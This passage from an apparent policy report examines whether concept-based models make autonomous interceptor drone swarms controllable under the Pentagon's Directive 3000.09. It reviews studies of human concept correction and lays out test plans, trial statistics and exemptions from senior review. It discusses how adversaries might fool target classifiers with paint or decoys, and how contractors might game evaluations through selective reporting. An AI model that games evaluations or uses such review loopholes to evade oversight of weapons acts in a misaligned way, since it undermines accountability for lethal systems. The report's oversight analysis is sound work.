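where *H* is the uncertainty of the concept prediction, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even guess. At a predicted probability of 0.5 the residual disappears, and at 0.9 about 53 per cent of it remains. In one test, on noisy animal pictures with most of the concepts missing, this improved accuracy after correction by up to about 48 per cent over the popular design.

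MixCEM has limits that matter for a swarm. It did not always recover its full accuracy when concepts were missing, and it may fail in conditions so bad that the expert can't recognise the concept either. It also relies on the model becoming less certain in unfamiliar conditions. The models did so on average, but an interceptor that classifies a friendly drone as an attacker with 99 per cent confidence would keep about 92 per cent of the residual.

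### When people make the corrections

In nearly all of these tests, a program with access to the correct answers supplied the corrections. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a study of cancer scans, also used such a program and found that the benefit varied greatly between tasks. Correcting concepts raised diagnostic accuracy by 0.011 for masses and 0.139 for lung nodules, on a common scale that runs up to 1. The method assumes someone already knows which predictions are wrong, as the paper acknowledges, but an operator has to find that out first.

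#### Simulated people who make mistakes

Researchers have often replaced the perfect program with a simulated expert who is sometimes wrong. In the cartoon-robot task, a concept model was right 84.5 per cent of the time by itself. An expert who was right about four concepts in five raised this to 88.6 per cent by checking only the one concept most likely to change the answer. When the same expert checked every uncertain concept, accuracy was 86.0 per cent. After the first check, the expert's errors lowered accuracy more than the extra corrections raised it.

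It also matters which concepts the expert gets wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the simulated expert with a language model that was about as accurate overall but did no better than chance on knees. The model's corrections brought 11 per cent of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, against 42 per cent for the expert's. An operator who recognises 80 per cent of aircraft could likewise be almost useless if the other 20 per cent are the ones the interceptors misidentify.

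People can also be unsure, and most concept models handle this badly. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let simulated users enter a probability, such as 0.7, instead of a definite yes or no. Even a little uncertainty made corrections much less effective in models that had learned only from definite values. Training on uncertain labels helped, up to a point. If the convoy's display offers a "probably friendly" button, the developer needs to have trained the model on uncertain labels.

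Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead let the model decide when to ask. Each concept gets an extra possible output, which means "ask the person". A wrong value costs 1, whoever supplied it, and every question costs λ. It therefore pays to ask only when

chance that the model is wrong > chance that the person is wrong + λ

If the operator misjudges 10 per cent of aircraft and λ is 0.05, an interceptor should ask the operator when its own chance of error is above 15 per cent. The results are sensitive to the choice of λ. In a synthetic test with λ below 0.05, the system left every final decision to the person, which would overwhelm an operator supervising 24 interceptors.

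#### Real people

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study with real people. Its 705 participants judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two kinds of sparrow a photograph showed. Each person saw ten items, and the model's answer was wrong for two of them. Some participants had no help, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change those concepts.

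| Participants who could change concepts | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that they changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that they changed | 9% | 5% |
| People who never changed any | 36% | 35% |
| Correct decisions, items where they changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
| Correct decisions, items where they changed none | 83% | 79% |

Overall, people who could change concepts did no better than people who could only look at them, in either the sparrow task or the email task. Their changes targeted wrong concepts more often than chance would predict, but they left most of the wrong ones alone. Changing concepts was associated with better decisions only in the sparrow task, where concepts such as a striped chest are easy to see. Email concepts such as "operational tone" are more a matter of opinion. Sparrow participants who changed concepts were right 86 per cent of the time,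 compared with 79 per cent for people who saw only the model's answer. Those who made changes may have been more motivated to begin with, although leaving out people who made no changes made no such difference for emails.

These rates would be worrying in a swarm that is usually right, because unnecessary changes matter most when the model makes few errors. Let *q* be the share of concept values that are wrong. People who behave like the sparrow group fix 0.33*q* of all the values and spoil 0.05(1 − *q*), so they fix more than they spoil only if *q* is above about 13 per cent. For the email group, the figure is 29 per cent. If the interceptors misidentify 2 per cent of aircraft, an operator with the sparrow group's rates would fix about seven mistakes and make 49 new ones in 1,000 identifications. A trained operator should do much better, and people may change fewer values when errors are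 rare.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had a concept model advise 12 clinicians with experience in dermatology, who diagnosed skin conditions from pictures, and 104 amateurs, who played the card game blackjack. Corrections usually made the concept values more accurate but did not significantly improve the decisions. The clinicians' corrections seldom altered the model's diagnosis, apparently because the model gave little weight to the concepts they changed.

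Correcting the model did seem to affect trust, but in opposite directions for clinicians and blackjack players. The model was right about 70 per cent of the clinicians' pictures. Clinicians who made no changes agreed with it 82 per cent of the time, which suggests that they trusted it too much. On the pictures where clinicians made changes, they had agreed with its first answer only 66 per cent of the time. Blackjack players who made changes agreed with the model more afterwards, but did not play significantly better. The groups were small, so both patterns are uncertain.

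Nearly half of the clinicians' 93 changes, and about two-thirds of the players' 243, were partial or repeated adjustments to a value rather than simple corrections, often made to see how the model would react. That is a sensible way to learn about a model that gives advice, but an operator who set a friendly drone to "attacker" out of curiosity could cause an armed interceptor to destroy it. Operators would therefore need a simulator or a preview in which to experiment.

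No published study appears to have had people correct the concepts of a swarm, or of any other team of robots. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis that develops concept models for such agents, says that researchers rarely test the models' promised benefits on people and calls such studies the most pressing next step. The closest experiment may be one from 2023 that Bogani and colleagues describe, in which concept-based explanations improved people's play in two game-like tasks. Each group had 15 people, who could not change the concepts. The main results of the email, sparrow, skin and blackjack studies do not include how long a correction took. Participants in those studies worked on one item at a time, and none had to judge an approaching threat.

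## Checking a concept-based swarm against each requirement

Suppose a contractor fits the convoy's 24 interceptors with concept models and tells the Pentagon that they now satisfy the directive. A hard model, which acts on concepts alone, controls whether an interceptor engages an aircraft, and a soft model, which also uses a residual, steers the interceptor. For each aircraft, the operator's display shows whether the interceptors classify it as an attacker, whether it is within range, and which interceptors are pursuing it. The operator can overwrite any of these values.

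The contractor is right about some of the six checks and wrong about others. For several, a status light, a fixed boundary or a stop command works better and is much easier to test.

### What the official guidance covers

The Department of Defense's most authoritative guidance on testing such systems is *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing systems in realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. This is close to what the second check needs, but the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, the method by which the interceptors learned. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the department plans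 to update it when test procedures for other methods mature.

Concepts partly fill this gap. The interceptors' action layers learned by reinforcement, but their concept layer learned from labels, so testers can measure it with the manual's standard methods. Two of these are precision, the share of aircraft classified as attackers that really were attackers, and recall, the share of attackers that the model classified correctly. A network trained on reward alone has no such layer. Despite the manual's exclusion, the contractor must still test the rest of the model, because the directive requires rigorous testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

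The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing while a system is still in development. It is broader than the manual, but it is only advisory. The department's companion volume, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI-enabled systems more generally.

A contractor's claim that it followed Pentagon test policy is weak evidence of a thorough test. In December 2025 the GAO compared that policy with selected leading practices and found them largely missing from the rules for the two purchasing routes that account for most spending on weapon systems.

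### The six checks, one by one

#### 1. Reading the system's status

A coloured light for each interceptor would satisfy the literal requirement. With green for patrolling, amber for pursuing and red for a fault, the operator could see the status of all 24 machines at a glance. When six interceptors leave the north side of the road to chase something, six lights turn amber. The concept display also labels each object they are chasing "attacker", so the operator can compare the label with the camera picture and see that the objects are birds.

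Operators still need the lights, because the concept display shows nothing about batteries, motors or radio links. The display also holds far more values than anyone can read, so the contractor's choice of which to show matters as much as the values themselves.

An assessor should ask for a trial in which trained operators face both attackers and birds. Some operators should have only the lights, and others the lights and the concept display. The second group must make the right decision more often in the time available. If it doesn't, the extra values are only taking up attention. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring three parts of an operator's awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. Testers could freeze the screen without warning and ask operators which interceptors are moving, why, and where they will be in ten seconds.

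#### 2. Understanding how it works and where it fails

A display shows how the model classifies an aircraft now, but not the model's limits, which hold across many situations. For example, an operator who sees "attacker, 0.97" cannot tell that the model often mistakes friendly quadcopters for attackers at dusk.

The Department of Defense manual calls for model cards, short documents that set out what a model is for, how it performed in various conditions and where it is weak. Commanders could read the card before setting the mission's limits, and operators could practise on the listed failures in a simulator. Concepts would make the card more useful, because testers could record errors under names that commanders recognise. For example, commanders can plan around "misidentifies one friendly quadcopter in 12 at dusk", but not around "mission success falls by 4 per cent".

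Testers could check understanding by describing 40 recorded situations, half of which ended with the swarm failing, and asking each operator and commander to predict whether it failed. Someone who is only guessing will get about 20 right, and will get 26 or more only about one time in 25. A score of 26 therefore suggests some knowledge of the swarm's limits, but a programme should set its pass mark higher.

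#### 3. Explaining and auditing it

Concepts help most with this check. Suppose an interceptor destroys the friendly surveillance drone. The log shows that interceptor 14 assigned "attacker" a probability of 0.93, that the operator did not change this value, and that the hard model then selected "engage". Investigators can replay the moment with a different value and see whether the interceptor still engages.

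The Department of Defense guidebook calls this kind of recording cognitive instrumentation. It means logging sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the path to each decision, so that testers can tell whether a failure came from a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. The guidebook warns that the volume of data can be overwhelming. It also warns that the records may still not make an AI component understandable, a problem that named values reduce.

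They do not remove it, because the log records the concept's value, 0.93, but not why the encoder arrived at it. In an example from the guidebook, a vision component might stop the vehicle whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. If that component displayed a concept called "stop sign", the value would look right until the vehicle came to a red billboard.

An ordinary flight recorder with camera footage would show what happened but not which classification led to it. That difference may soon matter in law, because proposed legislation described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* would require autonomous weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic". A concept log records part of the logic as well as the data, which any network can store.

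The assessor should have testers plant faults, such as a smeared lens, mislabelled training pictures or a range sensor that reads 10 per cent too high. The staff who would investigate a real accident then have to use the logs to find each fault within a fixed time. Answering that "the concept was wrong" is not enough, because it restates the problem without identifying the cause.

#### 4. Stopping it

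A concept display can help the operator notice that an interceptor needs to be stopped, but it cannot stop the interceptor. A stop command does that faster than a correction. In the invented timings below, an interceptor is ten seconds from hitting the friendly surveillance drone.

| Step | Stop command | Concept correction |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 4 s | 4 s |
| Work out which value is wrong and what it should be | not needed | 4 s |
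| Enter the command | 1 s | 3 s |
| Radio delay and turn | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 7 s | 13 s |

The operator can stop the interceptor three seconds before the collision, but a correction arrives three seconds after it. A good interface would let the operator hold one interceptor, correct the value and then release the interceptor, while the other 23 carry on.

Someone also has to check what the interceptors do after a stop command, because if all 24 land where they are, some may come down on the trucks. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a safety analysis of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Experts did the analysis after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight tests, and found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between person and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a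 handover safe might itself have been unsafe.

In the trial, timing should start when an interceptor turns towards a wrong target, and nobody should tell the operator that it has turned. The assessor needs the share of interceptors that broke off in time and the slowest result, both with the radio link working and with it jammed. The average alone could look good even if one attempt in five came too late.

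#### 5. Keeping to its limits or asking

The permitted strip along the road and the length of the mission are defined by numbers, so a small conventional program can enforce them. The program monitors the trained model and takes over if the model is about to break a rule, an approach engineers call runtime assurance. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, such a program can supervise any model that fits its interface, and developers who have validated the program need less evidence about the model it supervises. It is better to define these limits without learned concepts, because they have to hold even when the model is wrong.

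A limit such as "only uncrewed aircraft" depends on a classification, and a program that takes this classification from the concept layer will repeat that layer's mistakes. A separate sensor would help. The program could, for example, forbid attacks on anything that the radar measures as larger than a certain size. This would protect most small aeroplanes, but it would also prevent the interceptors from attacking large attack drones.

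Some limits depend on earlier events. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The concept "tank" still applies to each one and the swarm is still inside its permitted area, but it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. The same could happen when the convoy's drones go ahead to strike a column of trucks. A concept such as "belongs to the selected group" would be hard to predict once the group has split up. It would be safer to make the swarm get the operator's approval whenever the group changes shape.

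Testers should push the swarm towards each limit and compare its movements with independent tracking. They should accept no breach of an area or time limit, because any breach would mean a fault in a simple program. For limits that rely on classification, they should report the error rate, how often the swarm asked when it should have, and how often it asked unnecessarily.

#### 6. Correcting faults quickly afterwards

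Concept correction does not meet this requirement, because overwriting a value changes one decision and leaves the model as it was. But it can speed up repairing the model. A log of corrections would show the developer, for example, that "attacker" fails mainly for quadcopters at dusk, and each correction could become a labelled example for retraining. Someone would have to compare the corrections with the recordings first, because operators also make mistakes.

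Two measures are simpler and quicker. The commander can forbid attacks on quadcopters at dusk until the developer has fixed the fault, or the unit can go back to an earlier version of the software. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to support the ability to go back, but the earlier version may bring back old faults.

The assessor should time a repair from the first report of a planted fault until the unit has a tested replacement model. The replacement must also do as well as the old model on everything that already worked.

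#### The results together

| Check | What concepts add | Simpler means | Result to demand | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Status | A reason the operator can compare with the camera | Status lights | Better decisions than with lights alone | Can meet it, alongside the lights |
| 2. Functioning and limits | Named errors for the model card | Model card, simulator training | People predict failures well above chance | Does not meet it |
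| 3. Explanation and audit | A record of what the engagement decision rested on | Flight recorder | Staff trace planted faults to their causes | Largely meets it for engagement, less so for steering |
| 4. Stopping | Earlier notice that something is wrong | Stop command, automatic break-off | Share stopped in time, including under jamming | Does not meet it |
| 5. Limits | Classification for limits that depend on meaning | Fixed boundary, separate sensor | No breach of area or time; a measured rate for the rest | Meets only a small part |
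| 6. Later repair | Faster diagnosis, new labels | Temporary ban, earlier version | Timed repair with no loss elsewhere | Helps, but does not meet it |

### The case for the contractor

The contractor's best argument is that the directive's central standard calls for judgement, and concepts give the operator something to base it on. An operator with a stop command and a row of amber lights can act, but has little basis for judgement. Soldiers already use terms like "attacker" and "within range" about aircraft, and can check them against a picture without knowing anything about neural networks.

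These values can also be logged. The directive requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and they can learn far more from a log of named values than from a log of weights. The log can show that an operator saw a wrong value and did not correct it, or that the display never showed it. This makes it easier to decide whether the operator, the commander or the developer was at fault.

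The contractor can also point out that halting is dangerous when the convoy is under attack. If six of the 24 interceptors misclassify a friendly drone and the operator grounds them, the convoy loses a quarter of its defence. Correcting the drone's classification from "attacker" to "friendly" protects it and keeps all 24 interceptors in the air, which none of the simpler means can do.

### The case against the contractor

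The directive requires an understanding of the system's functioning, capabilities and limitations, and the Red Cross wants commanders to be able to predict the effects of an attack. Concept values describe the present moment, so an operator could read every one correctly and still not know that the interceptors fail in fog or that wreckage will fall on a village.

Concepts also describe what individual robots are acting on, so every value on the display may be right even if all 24 interceptors chase the first attacker and leave the trucks open to the second. In a simulated game of tag, Zabounidis and colleagues forced two defenders to pursue the same opponent, and the defenders' win rate fell. Each defender's target would have looked sensible by itself, and no single value would have shown that both had the same one. The researchers acknowledge that their concepts don't make a model's decision-making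 fully transparent.

The remaining problem is the residual. These interceptors destroy a target by flying into it, so a steering error can do the same damage as a wrong decision to engage. The contractor answers that the decision to engage uses a hard model, which has no residual, but steering uses a soft model. If that model steers an interceptor through the path of the friendly drone, the display will correctly show "friendly" until they collide. The hard model protects the friendly drone only if a separate program also keeps interceptors away from everything they have not been cleared to attack.

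The contractor's argument is sound for the checks on status and audit, and the opposing argument is sound for those on limits and effects. The opposing argument applies to any swarm that can be wrong as a group even when each member is right. The contractor could reasonably claim that concept models help an operator judge and correct individual identifications, as long as other equipment handles stopping and enforces the boundaries, but would still need evidence for this narrower claim.

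### A test plan

The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to start by running single components through large batches of simulated situations to find where performance begins to fail. They then conduct the expensive flights near that point, because they learn little from a test that the system is certain to pass or fail. If the flights and the simulation disagree, the simulation probably contains a mistake, and the testers should correct it and repeat the batch.

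**Concept accuracy in the field.** The Department of Defense manual requires the final test to use data that the developer has never seen, including unfamiliar examples. Testers should report errors separately for attackers and friendly aircraft, because overall accuracy can be high despite frequent mistakes about whichever is rarer.

**Deception.** A specialist team should have a fixed time to try to fool the interceptors with paint, decoys or flight paths. For example, an attacker might follow the route that the surveillance drone usually takes home. The testers also need to know whether operators spotted the trick, because concept correction could help here. An operator who sees "friendly" beside an unfamiliar aircraft can change the label.

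To check whether a concept does what its name implies, testers change "attacker" to "friendly" in several hundred recorded situations and count how often the interceptor breaks off. They also change values that should make no difference and count how often the interceptor reacts anyway. They should run both tests on the steering model too, since its residual may counteract the change. The guidebook recommends giving testers an interface that lets them alter sensor readings and override the system's controls. The contractor should build this interface early.

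**Trained operators correcting in real time.** Errors in the test should be about as rare as in real use and occur without warning during a normal shift. Testers then add radio delays of one, three and ten seconds and record the share of errors that operators fix in time. The results show the commander how long the radio delay can get before correction stops being useful.

**Partial and mistaken corrections.** In some trials, the testers let the operator change only one of two wrong values. In others, they have the operator enter a false value, then measure how many interceptors act on it and how long the operator takes to notice and reverse it. An interface that makes a correction easy to enter but hard to undo should fail.

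**Lost links.** The guidebook lists network failures and slow responses among the faults testers should cause on purpose. For the convoy, testers should cut the link before a correction is sent, halfway through sending it, and after only some interceptors have received it. They should then check that each interceptor falls back on the behaviour the commander chose in advance.

**Group behaviour.** These trials need all 24 interceptors and should include feints, losses and attacks from two sides. The main measure should be how well the group covers the trucks. According to the guidebook, tests of the integrated system are necessary but cannot by themselves detect every emergent behaviour. A result for 24 interceptors is therefore weak evidence of how 40 would behave.

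#### Repeating the tests after a change

A pass applies only to the trained model that was checked, not to its design, because retraining can produce a different model even when the developer has changed nothing. The Department of Defense manual warns that several training runs on the same data can have this effect. It happened in the game of tag, where the soft model's win rate in simulated two-against-two games averaged 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.35 between training runs. Zabounidis and colleagues report that some runs did about as well as the hard model and others much worse.

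Repeating every test after each update would be slow, but computers can rerun the simulated ones overnight. Testers can then fly a smaller set, focusing on what the update was meant to change and on the situations where the swarm previously came closest to failing.

A swarm that learns during a mission is much harder to test, because it may change after the last test. The Department of Defense guidebook calls test results for such a system a snapshot. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could help in a forest but would be a serious handicap in a desert. Test results for Swarm Forge would also be snapshots if its drones adjust their own thresholds in the field.

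### How many trials are enough

The best result for concept correction on real robots is a win rate of 0.95 over 20 games, which is 19 wins. The true win rate could be quite different. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is the rate *p* at which 19 or more wins would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰ = 0.025

This gives *p* ≈ 0.75. The upper end is the win rate at which 19 or fewer wins would happen 2.5 per cent of the time, so 1 − *p*²⁰ = 0.025 and *p* ≈ 0.999. The result is compatible with losing anywhere from about one game in a thousand to one in four.

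Without correction, the same robots won five of 20 games, with an interval of about 9 to 49 per cent. The two intervals don't overlap, so the improvement was real. Zabounidis and colleagues found no other statistically significant improvement from correction, and luck could account for the smaller gains in simulation.

Weapons testers usually need to know how rare serious failures are. If failures happen at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

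| Claim: failures happen in fewer than | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 29 | 46 |
| 5% of cases | 59 | 93 |
| 1% of cases | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% of cases | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Twenty trials without a failure, by comparison, rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. The figures in the table are also valid only if testers set the number of trials beforehand and don't change the model during testing. If the swarm fails on trial 200 and the developer retrains it, the count restarts at zero.

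#### Trials that count for less than they seem to

A flight with 24 interceptors is not 24 independent trials, because all of them run the same model under the same sky. Let *m* be the number of identifications in each flight, and let ρ measure how far errors within a flight go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Then *N* identifications are worth only about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

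independent ones. Suppose testers make ten flights, with one identification per interceptor, and ρ is 0.5. They have 240 identifications, which are worth about 19. More flights on different days would add much more evidence than more interceptors per flight.

Conditions matter in the same way. If 300 trials without a failure include 15 at dusk, the testers can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent for that mixture of conditions, but only below about 18 per cent for dusk alone. They cannot run 300 trials for every combination of weather, terrain, targets and enemy tactics. The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system may face billions or trillions of combinations. The guidebook's solution is to vary several conditions at once according to a statistical plan, and to use each round of results to choose the next tests. This shows which conditions matter most, so the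 testers can save their long series of trials for those.

Comparing two displays takes fewer trials than proving that a failure is rare, but more than most published studies of robot operators have included. Suppose operators with status lights decide correctly 70 per cent of the time, and the contractor expects the concept display to raise this to 85 per cent. Testers need about 120 independent decisions with each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement. If six operators make all the decisions, testers need more, because decisions by the same person resemble one another.

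These calculations apply only when situations arise by chance, whereas an enemy looks for a situation that causes a failure and repeats it. If one pattern of paint makes the interceptors classify an attacker as friendly, the enemy will soon paint every drone that way, and a failure rate of under 1 per cent will rise to nearly 100 per cent. The deception tests should therefore produce a list of the tricks that worked and how long each took to find.

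### Passing on paper and failing in use

A trial in which a program made perfect corrections is the most misleading result a contractor can offer, because it shows the most that correction could achieve rather than what an operator would achieve. The assessor should ask who or what made the corrections, how they learned that a value was wrong, and how long they took. If a program made them, the result belongs in the developer's notes and doesn't count towards the operator trials.

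Questionnaires about trust are another poor substitute for operator trials, though they are cheap. The assessor should instead ask how often operators accepted a wrong identification and how often they changed a correct one.

A developer who has sole control over the concept list can pass every test of concept accuracy. The list will contain what the simulator can label and the model predicts well, and the tests will cover only those concepts. "Civilians on board" may be missing because it is difficult to predict, and accuracy scores would not reveal the gap. Before development starts, the assessor should show operators, commanders and military lawyers a set of situations and ask what they would need to see or change in each. The share of their answers that the list cannot express is a useful measure, which the contractor is unlikely to report unless asked.

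A system can also perform poorly even when its parts score well. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of modules and systems may not correspond directly to performance in operations. An encoder that classifies 99 per cent of pictures correctly may do worse on a vibrating drone at dusk, and an operator relying on its output may do worse still. A contractor who reports only the 99 per cent has left out both of these harder tests.

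Testers can make operators look better than they are, often unintentionally. Engineers who built the display may act as the operators. The briefing may reveal that a misidentification is coming, or half of the identifications may be wrong, which keeps everyone alert. In use, a soldier who did not build the system will be looking for one error among hundreds of correct values, perhaps in the second hour of a shift. If the trial conditions differed from these, the assessor should treat the result as an upper limit on how well operators will perform in use.

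Selective reporting is the hardest of these to detect from a final report. A contractor might train ten models, test them all and submit the best, or cut short a bad day of flying and blame a technical problem. The assessor should ask for a list of every trial the contractor started, with the software version and the reason for any that ended early. If the contractor picked the model because it had the best score, part of that score is luck, and the model needs a new set of trials.

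## Who approves a swarm, and which systems escape the check

A full list of a contractor's trials is useful only to someone with the authority to refuse the swarm. For some autonomous weapons, the directive gives that authority to senior Pentagon officials, who can stop a programme at two points. But it exempts several kinds of weapon from their review, and the convoy's 24 interceptors are probably exempt.

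### Two reviews and a working group

The first senior review comes before formal development, which starts at a decision point called Milestone B in the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review in others. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

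Besides considering human judgement, the three officials verify at the first review that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they verify that a full legal review is complete and that someone is monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the use of the weapon that could make it fail.

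Research needs neither approval. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology, which Breaking Defense explains as laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. A team could fly a swarm in experiments for years before any senior review. By then, the engineers may have chosen the concepts and built the display around them, so adding one that a reviewer wants, such as "civilians on board", would be expensive.

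The Autonomous Weapon System Working Group prepares the reviews but does not decide them. Horowitz said in 2023 that its job was essentially "to put the paper package together" for the senior officials, according to Breaking Defense. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the testing office and the Joint Staff, and all must be government employees or serving military. The under secretary for personnel and readiness, who sets training policy for these weapons, has no seat, which is odd because one of the things to verify is whether operators understand the weapon.

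### The convoy in the flow chart

The Department of Defense directive includes a one-page flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. Weapons covered by a previous approval are exempt, as are semi-autonomous weapons, some operator-supervised defences against equipment, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Senior officials review all other autonomous weapons.

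| What the 24 drones are for | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying any attack drone that threatens the crewed trucks, under supervision | No | Supervised defence of vehicles with people on board |
| The same, but nobody rides in the trucks | No | Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles |
| Defending the trucks when the operator cannot call off an interception in time | Yes | The drones are not operator-supervised |
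| Jamming the attackers' radios and nothing else | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Going ahead to find and destroy "enemy trucks" | Yes | Autonomous, and not a defence |
| Going ahead to destroy "that column of trucks", with no autonomous mode | No | Semi-autonomous only |

The first exemption applies only if the targets are equipment, the defence is local, and the attacks are "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning they come too fast or in too great a number. Forty attack drones arriving within a minute clearly qualify, but a single slow drone watching the road from a distance may not.

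The interceptors are most likely to fail the supervision condition. They lose the exemption if a test with a jammed radio shows that the operator cannot end an engagement in time and the interceptors do not break off by themselves. The contractor's results for the fourth check, on stopping the swarm, therefore also help determine who has to approve it.

The convoy's drones are hard to classify if they do two jobs. Suppose they choose their own targets when defending the trucks, but strike only columns the operator has selected when they fly ahead to attack. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon with an autonomous mode, and the exemption for defence does not cover an attack. Read literally, the directive requires senior review of the combined system, although neither job alone would need it. A programme office could argue that the exemptions depend on how a weapon is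 "intended to be used" and that each intended use is exempt. The working group can advise on such questions, but only if a service asks.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser, because the attack on them need not be fast or large. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in that clause. A robot carrying supplies through enemy territory might be free to fire on almost any equipment that threatened it, including a crewed tank. The interceptors are themselves autonomous vehicles, so a programme could send them ahead, let them strike armed trucks that threaten them, and call this self-defence. The directive does not clearly rule that out or specify whether an occupied truck counts as equipment.

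### What an exempt swarm still has to do

An exempt weapon doesn't need the senior officials' approval, but most of the other duties remain. The service that owns the interceptors must still test them realistically, give them an understandable interface, certify that operators have been trained, and have lawyers review them. Pentagon purchasing rules must also require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, which should be completed before formal development and again before fielding. An assessor of the convoy's interceptors should ask for that record first.

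However, the service that wants an exempt swarm assesses its own evidence that the interface and training let people exercise judgement, and it doesn't have to convince anyone outside the service. If a swarm needs senior review, three officials verify that its developers have demonstrated this. Self-assessment may be reasonable for a weapon that destroys only machines, and Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for defence against equipment may be legitimate. But serious errors can also happen with exempt weapons. Patriot air-defence launchers, which belong to the class the exemption was written for, fired in error in 2003.

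The Pentagon also wants to buy such weapons faster. A November memo aims to reform the long approval process for weapons that destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The interceptors could then skip senior review and go through a shorter purchasing process.

The directive does not cover unarmed robots, so the friendly surveillance drone needs no review under it, even if the interceptors choose their targets from its pictures. If engineers later arm that drone, the directive applies to it. Critics say some early armed drones escaped proper review because they first entered service without weapons. Human Rights Watch thinks the 2023 rules on modified systems arguably address this problem.

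The combatant commanders, who run US operations around the world, must also ensure that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. This duty may be the only safeguard against sending the interceptors forward to hunt trucks, because that might take only a new order, not new software.

### Changes and waivers

An approval covers the weapon that the officials reviewed. They must review it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the approval.

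Suppose the officials have approved the drones for striking trucks in open desert. Retraining the model to recognise one more kind of friendly vehicle would need new tests but probably not a new review. Adding boats to the targets, or moving the drones to a city, would probably need a new review. If the officials approved the swarm partly because operators could read and correct its identifications, replacing the hard concept model with an ordinary network would remove a reason for the approval. That change might still look like routine engineering, because the drones would do the same job in the same place.

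The directive compares a modified weapon with the approved version, not the previous one, so ten small updates to a model can add up to a substantial difference even if none is substantial by itself. Swarm Forge's plan to let drones adjust their own thresholds in the field could produce such a series of changes without any engineer deciding on it. The directive does not make anyone responsible for tracking the cumulative change.

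In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive neither defines urgency nor limits how long a waiver lasts. A service that receives a waiver must still test the weapon, train its operators and review its legality, but the service itself judges whether it has met these requirements, as it does under an exemption.

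Congress has since added a check on waivers. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the 2026 defence act, requires the Pentagon to inform the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, so a swarm could be in combat for four weeks before the committees hear of it. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last.

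### Has anyone held a senior review?

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review. Every candidate up to then may have been exempt, still in research, or covered by a waiver. When campaigners asked again at a briefing in January 2023, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons, though the department was "constantly having conversations" about which ones might need review. DefenseScoop (2024) reported in December that officials were still saying little about which systems had been reviewed and with what result.

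*Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, from the 2025 U.S. defence act, has since required the Pentagon to report to Congress every year until the end of 2029. Each report must list the weapons that officials have approved, refused or given waivers, and those still under review. The first was due by 31 December 2025 and had to cover all earlier periods that the secretary considered relevant. The reports go to the defence committees and must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but the law does not require anyone to publish them.

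Outsiders cannot easily tell from a drone or its marketing whether it needs senior review, because the same drone can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its orders. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which could plausibly count as autonomous. The company markets them as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. On that account, they are semi-autonomous in use and would need no senior review, provided nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode.

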